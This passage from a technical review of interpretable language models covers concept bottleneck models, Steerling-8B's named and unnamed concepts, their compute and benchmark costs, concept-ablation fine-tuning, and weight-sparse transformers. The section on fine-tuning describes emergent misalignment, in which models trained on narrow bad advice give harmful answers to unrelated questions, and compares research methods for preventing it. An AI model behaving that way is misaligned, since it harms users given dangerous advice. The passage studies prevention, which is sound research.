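where p is the probability the classifier gives to each concept. With four kinds of news, the penalty is −0.17 if the classifier gives 97% to one kind and 1% to each of the others. It reaches its lowest value, −1.39, at 25% each.

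Sun and colleagues tested the result by turning up one concept unit and checking whether the model wrote about that concept. They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent writing.

| Text collection | Steering success, without adversarial training | Steering success, with it | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, concept model without adversarial training | Perplexity, concept model with it |
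|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| AG News | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia) | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

Sun and colleagues consider the perplexities similar, since badly broken sentences can reach about 500. But the full concept model has higher perplexity than the ordinary model on three of the four datasets, and its perplexity on Yelp is twice as high. Most of the increase on Yelp and AG News appeared even without adversarial training, which removes concept information from the free layer. On SST2, adversarial training was the main cause, doubling the perplexity.

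*Concept Layers* (2025) objects that these models are specific to one task and rely on another language model to supply the concepts. A general-purpose model needs a far larger list of concepts.

### Thirty-three thousand names and a remainder

Madsen and colleagues built such a list for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. They had language models tag millions of documents, merged the tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained an annotator to label the whole pretraining collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The labels apply to passages, so they don't show which word expresses a concept. The training loss allows for this by combining the concept's scores across a passage:

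passage score = 1 − product of (1 − score at each masked token)

If a passage has two masked tokens and the concept scores 0.5 and 0.4 on them, the passage score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

Before choosing a token, Steerling splits its representation into three parts:

representation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The named part is the sum of one vector per concept, each multiplied by that concept's score. The unnamed part is the same kind of sum over 101,196 vectors whose meanings nobody specified. The residual is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, a token's score is also the exact sum of the contributions from these three parts.

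Madsen and colleagues report how much of the prediction passes through concepts:

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

This contribution was 0.851 after pretraining, 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction tuning, so the residual's share fell to about a tenth. But the measure combines named and unnamed concepts. If the named part adds 3.0 to a token's score, the unnamed part 4.0 and the residual 0.5, the contribution is 7/7.5 = 0.93. It is still 0.93 if the named part adds only 0.5 and the unnamed part 6.5. In a smaller model, compressing the unnamed vectors lowered the contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, which suggests that the unnamed part accounts for much of it.

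The split itself removes nothing from the backbone's output, because the residual is defined as the remainder and the three parts always add up to the original. Training pushes the model towards named concepts by applying a concept loss, randomly switching off the residual, and sometimes replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. This constrains the model much less than the strict bottleneck that Koh and colleagues used to classify birds.

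In a stricter version, Madsen and colleagues removed the residual altogether from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. This version still kept its unnamed concepts, so a model restricted to the named ones would probably lose more accuracy.

Another experiment by Madsen and colleagues resembles the result for CI-CBM, in which the penalty hardly affected accuracy but the names depended on it. When they phased out the true labels completely during pretraining, the model's ability stayed the same. But the match between each concept's name and the words the concept promotes, as rated by a language model, stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept using the labels half the time.

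The unnamed part can also hold concepts that nobody planned. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), by Guide Labs, the company that developed the model, describes thousands of concepts that Steerling learned without labels. One identifies British spelling, and another covers the word "you" in six languages. A person can name such a concept after training, so the designer doesn't have to foresee every concept the model will need.

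*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) independently tested how well Steerling's named concepts can be controlled. Suppressing a group of related concepts drove the probability of the group's words close to zero, a sharper effect than in the other models tested. However, the test also changed Steerling's early layers, whereas in the other models it changed only the concept scores. The paper also points out that Steerling's architecture doesn't guarantee that its concepts stay separate, because only the training objective keeps them apart.

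### The price in compute and test scores

To estimate how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute. Their fits imply that, at the best model size for each amount of compute, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 4.1% for an ordinary left-to-right model and 4.7% for one with concepts. The concept models improve faster because the smallest ones are at a large disadvantage. The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only 4% in Steerling.

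Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed penalty that doesn't grow with scale. Their results give good reason to think it doesn't grow over the range they tested, but are weaker evidence of its final size. Small models have a handicap that fades with scale, which makes it hard to see how much of the penalty would remain once the module is a negligible part of the network.

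The full-size Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size from other developers averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. They were also trained on different data, and most of them generate text from left to right, so the six-point gap doesn't show how much interpretability affects performance. Training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on Steerling's data with the same amount of compute would measure that effect directly.

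### Learning maths, code and instructions later

Sun and colleagues measured only finished models. Steerling went through two more rounds of training with its concept module in place, so it is the best evidence on later learning in a concept-constrained language model.

Mid-training added 150 billion tokens with more maths and code. Accuracy rose from 14.0% to 44.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 4.9% to 8.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Madsen and colleagues tightened the constraint at the same time, switching off the residual in 30% of cases instead of 10% and limiting each prediction to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. The model could still learn a good deal. However, they also corrected a training schedule that had hidden too many words. The pretraining data also already contained some maths and code, so neither subject was new.

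A shorter trial, which trained the model on 10 billion tokens of nothing but code, came closer to a change of domain. HumanEval accuracy rose only from 4.9% to 6.1%, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 14.0% to 8.6%. An ordinary model might have done the same, and without one trained on the same code, the effect of the concepts can't be determined.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, allows a rough comparison with other models. These are the GSM8K scores that Madsen and colleagues list before and after it:

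| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 44.4 | 49.2 | 4.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.5 | 74.6 | 7.1 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.3 | 78.6 | 8.3 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 13.1 | 29.0 | 15.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 48.7 | 78.3 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.4 | 63.0 | 45.6 |

Steerling gained the least of the models in the table, while LLaMA 3 gained six times as much from nearly the same starting score. Lost plasticity could explain this gap, but the developers also used different instruction data and training methods. Steerling had also just been trained on extra maths, and OLMo 2, whose mid-training recipe it followed, gained only slightly more. A controlled test is needed to tell whether Steerling lost plasticity.

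Instruction tuning also raised the measure of overlap between Steerling's named and unnamed parts from 1.55 to 2.86, which is higher than it was after pretraining. The match between the concepts' names and the words they promote improved slightly, from 3.77 to 3.81. The concepts therefore still promoted suitable words, but the unnamed part carried more of the same information as the named part, which makes it harder to say which part is responsible for an answer.

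The loss for detecting named concepts stayed at 0.002 throughout, but this figure is nearly uninformative. The annotator assigns about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would score about 0.0023, so concept fidelity could have fallen considerably without changing the rounded figure.

### Fine-tuning with a concept taken away

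A designer can also use concepts to restrict what a model learns during fine-tuning. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which removes chosen directions from the representation while the model trains. CAFT blocks a few concepts and leaves the rest of the representation unconstrained, rather than requiring the model to use certain concepts.

The program removes the unwanted concept by projection. Suppose a representation is (3, 2) and the concept has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, so the program subtracts 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.96, −0.72), which has no component in the unwanted direction. The program applies the same projection to the training signal that flows back through the network, so training can't lower the loss by using that direction and has to rely on other features.

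One use is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad advice starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with several other methods in nine experiments on five families of language models. Every training set taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. One contained reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

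Riché and colleagues measured both traits because a method that stops all learning would prevent misalignment perfectly. On average, CAFT struck a worse balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than the best methods did. This is weak evidence against CAFT, because the uncertainty was large and Riché and colleagues had designed the best methods themselves. The result also doesn't show how much of the wanted learning was lost, since a worse balance can come from failing to suppress the unwanted trait.

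CAFT's effect on new learning should depend on which directions it removes. If the wanted skill also uses a removed direction, the model has to learn that skill another way or learn it less well. If CAFT removes too few directions, training can rebuild the unwanted trait from the remaining ones. Blocking an ability the model doesn't have yet is especially difficult, because there may be no clear direction to remove. Riché and colleagues included such a case, a letter-shifting cipher applied to French answers. It was one of three experiments in which a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait before training. In those three, CAFT did slightly better than training with a prompt that asks for the trait, which was among the weakest methods.

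Other penalties restrict change more or less than CAFT does. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) selects internal features linked to misalignment and penalises fine-tuning only when it strengthens them in the harmful direction. Like the one-sided attention penalty of Pelosin and colleagues, it allows change in the opposite direction.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) goes much further for image-text models. Its method penalises any feature that was inactive in the original model and pushes every change in the representation to be a combination of features the autoencoder already has. Fine-tuning can then reweight existing concepts, but these constraints discourage it from adding new ones. This suits a task that needs only existing features, because it keeps out accidental cues, but it would also hinder learning a missing feature such as the sparrows' eye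 stripe.

### Readable circuits without named concepts

Training can also make a network easier to interpret without anyone naming its concepts beforehand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit connects to few others, which limits how much it can mix concepts.

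They then looked for circuits, meaning the smallest set of units and connections that can do a particular job. For each of 20 simple tasks, a program removed as many units as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level, replacing each removed unit's activity with its average value. At equal overall ability, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary one.

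One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. After training, researchers spent about a day per circuit working out these meanings.

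Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read but raises the model's loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both readability and ability. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. By comparison, Steerling's concept module adds a few per cent to the model's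 parameters, but it explains only the last step before the output and leaves the backbone opaque.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that even single weights in these models often have an explanation, far more often than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues evaluated their models after a single round of training, so they didn't test whether a sparse model can learn something new later. Their method doesn't tie units to meanings, so later training can change what any unit does. New connections may be harder to form, because after every training step the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A missing connection can appear only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight the program would otherwise keep. The small updates typical of fine-tuning may seldom do this, in which case the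 model would have to build new concepts mostly from the connections it already has. Training a finished sparse model and an equally capable ordinary model on a second programming language would test this.
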